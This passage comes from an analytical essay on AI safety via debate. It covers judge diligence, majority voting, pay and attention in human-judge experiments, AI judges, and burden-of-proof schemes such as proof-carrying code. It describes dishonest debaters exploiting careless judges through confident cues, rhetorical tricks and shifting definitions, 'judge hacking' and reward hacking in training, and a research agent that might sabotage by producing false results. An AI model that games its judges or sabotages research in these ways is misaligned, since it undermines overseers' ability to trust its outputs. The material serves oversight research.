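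Narrowing saves much more work on larger questions. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, one too many. Checking this directly would mean testing every number. Instead, Alice has to give a count for each half of the range, and she says 41,538 for the lower half and 36,961 for the upper. These add up to her original claim, so at least one must be wrong, and the other debater, Bob, points to the upper half. Alice splits that half in two, Bob points again, and after at most 20 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add pairs of figures and check whether one number is prime.

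The judge in a debate sees one line of argument out of a great many. That line is good evidence about the rest only if both debaters choose the arguments that serve them best. Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go, where a beginner can't evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end. Their central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a simple test of debate using pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture, and it identified 59.4% of digits correctly when the pixels were random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one wrong answer in advance. The experiment showed how much a judge can learn from a few well-chosen facts.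 It couldn't show whether people would pay attention to those facts, because the judge was a program and programs don't get bored.

Narrowing a dispute to a small question doesn't always make it easy to judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow to a single inference full of terms the judge has never seen. The judge can still check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but Irving and colleagues weren't sure that real people would do this well.

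### Reading 23 bits out of a million

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little a judge needs to read. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge has to read from the question and the debate to be sure of reaching the right verdict.

One of their methods, *cross-examination*, treats a computation as a network of simple steps called gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Alice writes down the result of every gate. Bob then either accepts the whole computation or names one gate whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, looks up Alice's values for its two inputs and its result, and checks them against the rule for that kind of gate.

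Suppose Bob names gate 700,001, an AND gate, and Alice wrote that its inputs were 1 and 0. The result should be 0, so Alice loses if she wrote 1, and Bob loses if she wrote 0. Bob can also win by showing that Alice's own working ends in the answer he gave. The judge doesn't have to understand what the computation was for.

The number of bits the judge reads is at most

log₂(*number of gates*) + 3

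For a computation with 1,048,576 gates, the judge needs to read 23 bits: 20 to identify one gate and three for its values. A computation a thousand times larger requires only ten more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for every question debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer can depend on every bit of the question, no method can do much better, even one in which the judge reads bits at random.

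This result limits how much the judge reads, but not how much the debaters do. Alice still has to write out a million values, and Bob has to find the mistake. It also assumes that the judge reads each bit correctly and applies the right rule. The judge in the proof is a machine, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the use of human judgment as an open problem.

A person who misread each bit 1% of the time would read all 23 correctly in only 79% of debates. Misreading the gate's number would probably lead the judge to a step where Alice had made no mistake, and Alice would win. In practice, software could find the disputed step and show it to the judge, who would then have one small question to answer, but the whole verdict would depend on that answer. A careless judge would have no second chance to notice a problem, unlike someone skimming a long report, who may miss one sign of trouble but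 notice another a few pages later.

### How good does a judge have to be?

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their theory treats judges as "limited but free of error". They worried that people might side with whichever debater agreed with their existing beliefs. Their suggestions included taking a majority vote, training judges, giving more weight to better ones, and avoiding questions that people judge badly.

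*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes debate as an amplifier. Debaters can win by explaining mistakes to a judge who is willing to drop false beliefs, or by giving a prejudiced judge the confirming evidence that judge likes. Irving and Askell therefore suggest that debate may work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. They call this "only intuition" and add that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short.

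In debate, a judge's diligence could matter as much as their ability. Suppose a judge checks the disputed point in some debates and always gets it right. In the rest, the judge relies on a cue that a liar can supply, such as a confident tone. A liar facing an honest opponent then wins every debate the judge doesn't check. Two honest debaters would each win half the time, so lying improves a debater's chances if the judge checks less than half the time. A judge who checks more often than that in the morning could fall below half by late afternoon.

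If the judge tossed a coin instead of following a cue, there would be no such threshold. A liar would win half of the unchecked debates and none of the checked ones, so honesty would be the better strategy even if the judge rarely checked.

### Five judges and a majority vote

Suppose five people judge each debate and the majority decides. Anyone who pays attention can tell which side is right, but 30% of judgments are careless. If careless judges guess at random, each judge is right 85% of the time and the majority about 97%. If they instead follow a cue from the dishonest side, each judge is right 70% of the time and the majority about 84%.

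| Careless judgments | One judge | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, guessing at random | 85% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 60%, guessing at random | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 30%, following the liar's cue | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 60%, following the liar's cue | 40% | 32% | 15% |

In the last row, each extra judge makes the verdict worse. Irving and Askell mention this danger, noting that a majority vote turns slightly good judgments into very good ones but makes slightly bad judgments worse. Similarly, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, says in his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that juries of debate judges help if the jurors' errors are fairly independent, but can amplify errors that the jurors share.

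The table also assumes that judges lose attention independently. If they all stopped paying attention during the same 30% of debates and followed the same cue, the majority would be right 70% of the time, no matter how many judges there were.

Debaters in training have a strong incentive to find such a cue. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls exploiting a judge's biases *judge hacking*. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate reduced reward hacking when the judge was an AI model, but the researchers still expect debate training to produce judge hacking by default unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. Human judges have different weaknesses, so the danger could be larger or smaller for them.

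### Judge error in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The argument would be that debate training has made the agent honest in most cases, that continued training will keep it honest, and that its few remaining mistakes can't add up to a disaster. The first two claims require judges who usually reward the honest side.

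Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by judges to "wash out" during training, so they worry only about systematic errors, such as those caused by arguments that play on emotions. In their sketch, an AI model judges the debates by simulating human judgment. A developer would therefore need evidence that people's systematic errors are limited and that the simulation doesn't add many more. Trial debates on mathematical questions could provide some of this evidence, because the right answers are known. But people might judge other subjects differently, and nobody yet knows how low the error rate has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect that getting good human judgments will be one of the hardest parts of their argument.

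Careless judges can make random or systematic errors. As with careless raters in RLHF, random guesses would do little harm, but the simulated judge could learn a habit that tired people share, such as favouring the more confident debater.

Some errors would get past even a careful judge. Buhl and colleagues describe a dishonest debater who defines a term one way in one part of an argument and another way elsewhere. Each part looks right on its own, so a judge who sees only the last disputed point won't notice the inconsistency. Cross-examination avoids this problem, but the newer method in their sketch, prover-estimator debate, doesn't.

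### Debaters choose the questions

Even a low error rate can mislead a developer, because the debaters decide which question a debate ends on. Suppose a debate could end on any of 10,000 questions, and the judge would get 100 of them wrong. In a test on randomly chosen questions, the judge would be 99% accurate. But if a dishonest debater could steer every debate to one of those 100, every verdict could be wrong.

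Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claim that people tend to get wrong. One version assumes that people err on at most a small share of questions, say 1%, but nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may overrule the judge on up to 1% of questions, so Alice can win only with an argument that holds up wherever those errors are.

This protects against human errors that nobody has identified, but Bob could also overrule answers that a true argument depends on, and Alice would then be unable to prove some true claims. A developer who set the limit too high would get a system that was safe but could settle few questions.

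The 1% limit also has to apply to a particular set of questions. If that set is the questions people usually answer, debaters can still concentrate on strange ones where people do much worse. If it is the questions on which trained debaters actually end, the developer can see those questions but still has to find out how often people get them wrong. The developer could compare ordinary judgments with those of a team that has more time and expertise, which would reveal some mistakes caused by haste but not the mistakes that the team makes too.

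The model also treats a person's error rate as fixed. It could be 1% for the first ten debates of a shift and 5% for the last ten, and the extra mistakes might be on different questions. A developer who measured the rate with fresh, well-paid volunteers would set the limit too low for tired raters.

### What other methods ask of people

Debate is one of several proposals, and they give people different jobs:

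| Method | What the person does | What happens if the person is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decides which side won, often on one disputed point | A liar may win |
| Critiques | Reads an answer and the flaws an AI found in it | Real flaws go unpunished, or invented ones count against a good answer |
| Recursive reward modelling | Judges work with help from AI assistants, which learned from people's judgments of easier tasks | Bad judgments on easy tasks produce bad help on harder ones |
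| Amplification | Splits a hard question into easier ones and combines the AI's answers | The AI learns from a poor split or a wrong combination |
| Prover-verifier games | Often nothing during training, when a program can do the checking, but may check the finished output | A wrong output gets through if the program missed the error too |

Critiques are the closest to debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested a setup in which a weaker AI judge saw a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument about that answer. A critique could save a human judge from searching for a flaw, but the judge would still have to decide whether the flaw was real. Irving and colleagues proposed longer debates partly because that decision can be too hard without a reply to the critique.

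Amplification requires more of people than debate does. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a related idea, *factored cognition*, in which a person divides a difficult task into parts that each take a manageable time. That person has to think about the whole problem, whereas a debate judge can often consider a single point. But carelessness may also be easier to detect in factored cognition, because an employer can see that a person has split a question badly but can't tell a careless vote in a debate from a careful one.

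In most of these methods, people do a smaller share of the work as training goes on. For debate, Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict the judge's verdicts. Amplification trains models to copy how people split questions and combine answers. People then need to be diligent mainly when producing the examples these models learn from.

### Do researchers model the judge's effort?

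These proposals acknowledge that people make mistakes, but they barely discuss why a judge would make an effort. *AI safety via debate* and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* discuss bias, training and the selection of judges, but not how to pay them or keep them interested. Irving and Askell come closest to addressing effort when they say that people's direct answers mostly reflect quick, intuitive thinking, and that debate should also draw on slower deliberation. For one informal debate, they limited the transcript to 3,000 words and asked judges not to spend more than 15 to 20 minutes on it. Those limits allow for a judge's limited patience, but they can't be used to predict what a judge would do with a thousand transcripts.

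The mathematical work almost entirely leaves out the judge's effort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human time as scarce and count how much of the debate a judge has to read, but the judge's accuracy doesn't depend on the reward for reading it. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, say that all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgment as a black box, using the judgments without modeling how people reach them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for example, deals with arguments whose flaws are too hard for the debaters to find, but its final round still relies on black-box human judgment.

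A few papers on related methods go further. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person questions a single AI system and may carry out a check incorrectly. Its guarantees depend on how often the check would pass a false claim and how often the person gets the check wrong, so the theory separates a weak check from a badly performed one. But it takes both rates as given and doesn't explain what would make a person more careful. *The Oversight Game* (2025) contrasts the "passive judge" in debate with its own model, in which the person makes strategic choices about oversight.

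Researchers who study paid raters already have suitable models. In Yin and colleagues' model, raters choose how much effort to make, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses contracts for people who compare AI answers and choose the quality of their work after seeing the terms. So the criticism that debate research takes diligence for granted is largely fair, although economists know how to model the judge's choice of effort.

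The simple pay model used earlier for reviewing drafts gives an idea of what it would add. Suppose a judge who makes an effort of *e* finds the truth with probability *e* and otherwise guesses between the two sides. The judge earns *R* for a correct verdict, and the burden of effort is again *e*²/2. The expected gain is

*R*(1 + *e*)/2 − *e*²/2

which is highest when *e* = *R*/2. A reward of 1 is therefore enough for an effort of 0.5, however rarely the AI systems are wrong. A rater reviewing drafts with a 1% error rate needed a reward of 50 for the same effort. The draft reviewer can be right 99% of the time without looking, but when two debaters contradict each other, a judge who doesn't look is right only half the time.

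Debate could therefore avoid incentive collapse, but only if the judge can't guess the winner. If Bob objects only when Alice seems to be wrong, and is right 99% of the time, judges will learn to side with him without looking, and the reward needed for an effort of 0.5 will go back up to 50. Bob could then start winning with false objections. Hiding the debaters' names wouldn't prevent this in cross-examination, because one side always writes out the working and the other always objects, so judges could still tell them apart. An employer could plant false objections among the real ones, as with sentinel tasks, and pay judges for rejecting them.

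### Can a developer afford careful judgments?

One reply is that if debate needs few human judgments, a developer can afford to get them right. For $1 million, it could buy 200,000 judgments from raters who earn $20 an hour and spend 15 minutes on each, or 2,000 judgments from panels of five specialists who each earn $100 for an hour's work. The second option makes sense if a model can learn to predict verdicts from 2,000 examples. Irving and colleagues expect such a model to need less data than the debaters do, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one.

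But the number of judgments may be large. Irving and Askell thought that training a very advanced system could take millions to tens of millions of short interactions with people. Ten million judgments would cost $50 million at the raters' rate and $5 billion at the specialists'. Their estimate dates from 2019 and was deliberately cautious, so it may be far too high, but nobody has shown that a few thousand judgments would be enough.

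Some arguments also take more than one judgment to settle. Li and colleagues consider a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject support it. Alice says two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, Alice must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a miscounted paper by picking one of these at random. If Alice says only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single miscounted paper would change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues' method lets Bob reject an argument like the second one for being too sensitive to small errors.

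Each paper may rest on further claims, which Bob can test in the same way. If an argument has three layers and Bob has a one-in-four chance at each, a single run of the debate has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching a lie. It would take about 190 runs, each ending in one human judgment, to be 95% sure of catching it. That is far fewer than the 970,299 final questions in an argument that branches 99 ways at each layer. Li and colleagues prove that no method that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better.

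However, repeating the debate makes random mistakes matter more. If judges wrongly ruled against an honest Alice in 1% of runs, there would be about an 85% chance of at least one wrong ruling in 190 runs. The developer therefore couldn't reject every answer that lost once, but it could ask a more careful panel to recheck each ruling against Alice. If Alice were honest, that would mean about two rechecks per question.

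Spending more on each judgment buys time and expertise but doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, as Jain and colleagues found when they paid raters a bonus for accuracy. Judges are easier to supervise, though, when there are fewer judgments. A developer buying 2,000 judgments could ask each specialist to write down what they checked and have a colleague read the notes, which would be much harder with 200,000.

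## How did experiments get human judges to pay attention?

The theory of debate assumes that the judge reads the point in dispute. Researchers who try debate on real people have to find judges, give them a reason to read, and decide what to do about the ones who don't.

The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) were employees of New York University, most of them students on its debate team. Later teams hired strangers online. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks sway judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues) tested whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied simpler kinds of help, and its extended version, *Confirmation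 bias* (2025), describes a preliminary experiment more fully.

| Experiment | Judges kept | Pay | Steps to secure attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 university employees | Hourly, whatever their score | Leaderboard; right answer shown after each debate | 84% with debate, 74% with a single adviser |
| Recchia and colleagues, preliminary | 192 Prolific workers, after replacing those who rushed or failed a comprehension test | £18.16 for about an hour; half knew of a possible £6 bonus | Minimum average of two minutes per question | 71% with an AI's help; 75% for the AI alone |
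| Recchia and colleagues, main | 106 Upwork freelancers who had done a trial version | Higher than in the preliminary experiment | About 20 minutes of research per question | 73% to 74%; 75% for the AI alone |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 of 400 Prolific workers | $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus $0.50 for a right verdict | Comprehension test, practice round, minimum viewing times | 51.5% |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 of about 690 Prolific workers, over five experiments | Averages of £10.40 to £19.63 an hour | Attention check; debaters limited to 100 words a turn | 41.3% before debate, 57.6% after |

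Every question had two possible answers, so someone who guessed would be right about half the time.

### Fifty cents for a right verdict

Liu and colleagues went furthest in making people read. Each of their judges followed one debate about a detective story, in which one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges never saw the story. They first had to answer a question about the task, and anyone who got it wrong twice left without pay. They then opened the debate's six turns in order, and had to stay on each turn for the time it would take to read at 600 words a minute, shown by a countdown.

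A judge could have clicked through a whole debate in 61 to 83 seconds, faster than most people could read it. The researchers therefore also dropped 29 people who averaged more than 400 words a minute, and two who couldn't say afterwards what had happened in the story.

The bonus probably mattered less than the countdown. To save money, the researchers cut the bonus for a right verdict from a planned $1 to 50 cents. If careful reading raised a judge's chance of being right from 50% to 60%, it added five cents to the expected bonus, which is what the judge earned in ten seconds at the study's rate of $18 an hour.

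Michael and colleagues relied on competition instead. Their judges gave each answer a probability, could ask for more rounds of debate, and appeared on a leaderboard ranked by their average score, which was

*log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds*

A judge who assigned 80% probability to the right answer scored −0.32, and one who assigned 90% scored −0.15. Each additional round lowered the score by 0.05, so another round was worth requesting if it was likely to raise the judge's confidence in the right answer from 80% to 90%.

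Even these judges were often careless. The researchers reviewed the debates that ended in a wrong verdict and found that in 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. They suggest making judges wait for an extra round or raising the reward for a correct verdict.

Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment came closest to testing the effect of pay. They told half of their 192 participants about a possible £6 bonus, which made no detectable difference to accuracy. But the bonus depended on how much a chatbot improved on 72 other questions when it imitated the participant's way of questioning, not on whether the participant's own answers were right. Nobody earned the bonus, and participants would have found it hard to know how to earn it.

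### Did debate help the people who read it?

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges answered questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read, while debaters could quote short passages from the stories. The judges were right 84% of the time when two people argued opposite sides. They were right 74% of the time in *consultancy*, where they heard from one adviser, whom the researchers had told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The comparison was not fully controlled, because the debates began in February 2023 and the consultancies in June, with a somewhat different group of people. When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage.

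Carro and colleagues used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and asked laypeople about developments such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror-image molecules. In the basic debate experiment, 92 participants chose between two statements, read a debate about them, and chose again. Of these, 20.7% switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4.3% switched from right to wrong. Among the 80 who consulted a single AI adviser instead, about as many people abandoned the right statement as adopted it, so accuracy barely changed (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger rise than debate produced.

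That is encouraging for debate, but some of the improvement may be luck. The debate group started at 41.3%, so guessing the second time would have raised its score by almost nine points. With groups this small, chance could also explain why its final score was higher than the consultancy group's. Pay averaged £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy, as Carro and colleagues had adjusted it when they learned how long each task took. If the better-paid judges read more carefully, part of debate's advantage came from the higher pay.

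Researchers also grouped judges who had read the same debate into threes and counted the majority's choice, which was right 62.5% of the time. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%. Simple voting did about as well as expected, since three independent judges who were each right 57.6% of the time would produce a correct majority 61.3% of the time. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

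Liu and colleagues' judges did no better than guessing, despite the countdowns. In most debates, the researchers had instructed one debater to use one of four rhetorical tricks: padding its argument, using legal jargon, reasoning fallaciously, or building its whole argument around the facts it had stated first. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Each trick seemed to help, but the study was too small to confirm the effect of any single one.

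The size of the shift depends partly on how the researchers chose the debates. They kept a manipulated debate only if it had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved none in the opposite direction. They also told the debaters which tricks to use, so the experiment doesn't show how often debaters would come up with such tricks in training.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the experiment used only four stories and fixed the order within each one. The honest side may have spoken first in the two easier stories.

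It is also unclear how well a judge's confidence predicts accuracy. Carro and colleagues found that people who were more confident after a debate were right more often, with accuracy reaching 75% among the most confident. In Liu and colleagues' study, the judges who reported the most confidence were right less than half the time. A developer who wanted to keep only confident verdicts would first have to find out whether confidence predicts accuracy for its own judges and questions.

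### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the chatbot or people working alone. This seemed encouraging for human oversight because the participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts.

Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and suggest a less flattering explanation, that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. On 399 exam-style factual questions, people were right less often the more they talked to the chatbot, and they did best when they hadn't sent it any messages. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model.

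This strategy can score higher than either the person or the chatbot alone, even if the person checks nothing. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and accepts the chatbot's answers to the rest, of which 75% are right. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75, or 82.5%. But the person catches no errors outside their own knowledge, and the strategy loses its advantage over the chatbot once the chatbot knows everything the person knows.

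The transcripts don't prove that people did this, because they may have had longer conversations about harder questions. The pattern was also missing from questions about a long story, which nobody could have answered from memory.

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer unaided, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. They hired freelancers for a longer and better-paid job than the preliminary one, and told them that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right. For each of 48 questions, the freelancers gave their own view, read GPT-4's answer, and spent about 20 minutes researching online, which added up to about 16 hours of research per person.

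GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so a freelancer who accepted every answer unread would have scored 75%. After doing their research, the freelancers averaged 73% to 74%. Half of them also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4, but the list made no detectable difference overall.

Researching GPT-4's answers made the freelancers more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Many looked for evidence against an answer, found none, and took that as support. One, stuck on a legal question, wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes, and these freelancers started out believing the AI was probably right.

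Most of these failures seem to come from inability rather than unwillingness. The freelancers put in the time, but a layperson with 20 minutes may not find the exception to a rule of evidence, or recognise it on the page. The suggested questions didn't help much. Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

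Judges may benefit more from reading an argument for the other answer than from doing another search. In the preliminary experiment, half the participants read the AI's case for each of the two answers before questioning it. They did better than the other participants when the AI's own answer was wrong, but not detectably better overall. Debate is supposed to help a judge who already leans towards the AI in roughly this way.

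### What happens when researchers drop careless judges?

Suppose 100 people judge a debate. Seventy read it carefully and are right 80% of the time, while the other 30 skim it and guess, so they are right half the time. If the researchers drop the skimmers, they will report 80% accuracy. That fairly measures how well debate works for people who read it, but a developer who used all 100 verdicts would get 71%. If the skimmers instead followed a cue from the liar and were right only 30% of the time, the developer would get 65%.

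Dropping 31 judges can't have changed the result of Liu and colleagues' study much, because even if all of them had been wrong, accuracy would have fallen only from 51.5% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues lost more than a quarter of their participants. They removed some at random, to balance people who started with true and false beliefs, but others had failed the attention check or finished too quickly.

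Dropping judges who fail an attention check can also distort a comparison. Carro and colleagues checked attention after the debate or consultation. If one format was duller, more of its careless judges would have failed the check, leaving a more diligent group than in the other format.

Some selection happened before the studies began. Liu and colleagues accepted only people whose previous work on Prolific had all been approved, and Recchia and colleagues used freelancers who had already completed a smaller version of the task. This made people who rush such jobs less likely to get in.

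A developer could reply that it can screen its own judges with the same tests and timers and discard the same hasty verdicts, so the figure it needs is accuracy among attentive judges. Screening is also cheap. Discarding 31 of 400 verdicts raises the cost of each usable verdict by about 8%, and discarding 183 of 690 raises it by 36%.

This is a good answer for a developer that hires judges, but the screens test reading more than thinking. A judge can look at a phone while the countdown runs. Liu and colleagues' memory question asked only for the story's main event, such as a briefcase going missing, which a judge could learn from the opening turn.

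Most of these judges also did very little judging. Liu and colleagues' participants read one debate after a short practice round. Someone who judged debates for months could learn how long to wait and what the checks looked like. Attention can fade much sooner, as it seemed to among Anthropic's testers, who caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Nobody can screen a chatbot's users, and if the chatbot showed the man with the sore back a debate about ibuprofen, he could skip to the end.

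### An experiment on pay and attention

None of these studies varied both pay for right verdicts and enforced reading, so we don't know how much either contributes. An experiment could vary both by using debates with known answers and randomly assigning judges to one of six conditions. All judges would earn a flat fee. A third would earn nothing more, a third would earn an extra $0.50 for each right verdict, and a third would earn an extra $5 for each. Half of each group could skip ahead freely, while the other half would have to wait for a countdown and answer a question about the exact point in dispute.

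Each judge would work through perhaps 20 cases, enough to get bored. Some cases would have a single adviser instead of two debaters, to test whether debate keeps its advantage when people skim. In some debates, the dishonest side would use the tricks that Liu and colleagues tested. The researchers would record how long people spent on each turn and count every verdict, including those of people who plainly hadn't read anything. They could also report the attentive judges' results separately.

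The experiment would need about 350 independent verdicts in each condition, or 2,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. At roughly $5 a verdict, which is what Liu and colleagues paid, that would cost about $10,500, not counting the larger bonuses. If each judge supplied 20 verdicts, the experiment would need more of them, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other, but it would still be cheap by the standards of AI research.

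If the $5 bonus helped only the judges who were free to skip, a developer could use a countdown instead of the bonus. If neither pay nor enforced reading helped, the judges probably couldn't settle the question, and the developer would need better experts or clearer debates.

Pay and enforced reading might also help judges with ordinary debates but not with manipulative ones. Jain and colleagues' study gives some reason to expect this, since a bonus didn't stop its raters from following an AI's mistaken reasoning.

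### Do AI judges check more reliably?

An AI judge doesn't get tired, and a developer can run one on every debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model was both proposer and critic, and the weaker one judged whether the proposed solution was right.

On three of the pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score, which weights right and wrong solutions equally, by 7 to 16 points over hearing from the proposer alone. Much of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. Nearly all of it came from the critic's first statement, so later rebuttals added cost without measurably improving accuracy.

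The critic made no detectable difference on the other two pairs, and the transcripts suggest why. Elasky and colleagues looked at correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had worked through the problem instead of just repeating what it had been told:

| Judge | Checked for itself without a critic | Checked for itself with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| The three judges that benefited | 78% to 100% | 91% to 100% |
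| gpt-oss-20B | 67% to 82% | 16% to 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% to 67% | 25% to 53% |

The last two judges could check, since they usually did when there was no critic. Once a critic had given an opinion, they more often summarised it and moved on. A model can therefore fail to check even when it is able to, because of its training and instructions rather than boredom.

More checking might not have helped those two pairs, because their critics were also no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The experiment had only five pairs, too few to separate the two explanations.

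Developers can correct a careless AI judge in ways they can't correct a careless person. They can rewrite the judge's instructions, require it to run a test on the disputed code, and reject any verdict submitted without a test. Elasky and colleagues recommend finding out, before using a system, whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

On factual questions, debate had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already answered most questions correctly without a debate, which left little room for improvement. Developers have since released stronger models, which may judge more accurately.

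Adding more AI judges didn't solve the problem either. Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from true or false beliefs and put them on panels. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When a panel of three had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, partly because members with the right answer switched to the majority's. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of seven that mixed different models and personalities.

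AI judges are open to judge hacking too. Debate reduced reward hacking in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. But Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training against a weaker AI judge improved answers to math problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

A developer can detect an AI judge's mistakes on programs and logic puzzles by comparing its verdicts with known answers. Where no answer key exists, the developer has to test the judge against people's verdicts, and if those people skim, the developer may approve a judge that shares their mistakes.

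## What should an AI system have to prove for itself?

Better pay, planted errors and debates all leave the checker to decide whether something is wrong. An institution can instead require whoever makes a claim to provide evidence for it, and reject the claim if they provide none. Lawyers call this duty the *burden of proof*.

### Who brings the evidence, and what if nobody does?

A burden of proof combines a rule about who has to produce evidence with a rule about what happens if they don't. If a builder sues a customer over an unpaid bill, the builder has to show that the customer owes the money. A builder who shows nothing loses, even if the customer has no evidence either.

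Most chatbots leave users to look for evidence, and an answer stands if the user doesn't check it. For example, a man with a sore back who takes ramipril might ask whether he can take ibuprofen and get a plain yes. A developer could reverse both rules by requiring the assistant to quote an official page on taking the two drugs together. If the assistant couldn't, software would replace its answer with advice to ask a pharmacist.

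The rule that an assistant must withhold any answer it can't support with a quotation matters most for users who won't check. If unsupported answers still appeared, quotations wouldn't make users who never read them any safer. Withholding those answers protects these users even if they do nothing, but they also lose any right answers the assistant couldn't support.

### Why ask the producer?

The usual argument is that the burden should fall on whoever can produce the evidence with the least effort. An assistant that has just read the NHS page can quickly copy out the relevant sentence, while the patient would have to find the page first.

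The producer also has to do the work only once. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) makes this argument about scientific papers. An author knows which evidence supports which claim but writes it up as prose, so every careful reader has to work it out again. Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint", a map of how the paper's claims, evidence and assumptions are linked. If a blueprint took an author ten hours and saved each careful reader two, it would save time overall from the sixth reader onwards.

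Evidence is useless if an AI system can produce it just as easily for a false claim as for a true one. A chatbot can write "I have double-checked this" under any answer, but it can't so easily support a false answer with a sentence that software will find word for word on the NHS website. The evidence also has to be quick to check, or the reader ends up doing the work.

An AI system could supply several kinds of evidence, listed here roughly from the least diligence to the most:

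| What the AI system supplies | What software can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Every step | Whether it proves the right statement |
| A test that anyone can run | Whether the result happens again | Whether the result matters |
| An exact quotation and its source | Whether the words are on the page | Whether they support the claim, and whether the page is right |
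| An answer only when it is confident enough | How often it was right on similar questions | How many errors to accept |
| An explanation written to be easy to check | Usually very little | Each step of the explanation |

### Proofs that a computer can check

George Necula described a system of this kind in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). Computers often have to run programs written by strangers, and a faulty or malicious program could overwrite other programs' memory. In Necula's scheme, the computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may use only its own memory. The stranger sends the program along with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's computer works out from the program what the proof has to establish, then checks the proof step by step. If the proof is missing or wrong, the computer does not run the program.

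Finding such a proof can be hard, but checking it is quick and mechanical. The owner doesn't have to trust the stranger or even know who wrote the program. Tampering with the program doesn't help an attacker, because the altered program will either fail the check or still be safe. But the policy covers only what its author thought to include, so a program that deletes all the owner's email could pass a policy that mentions only memory.

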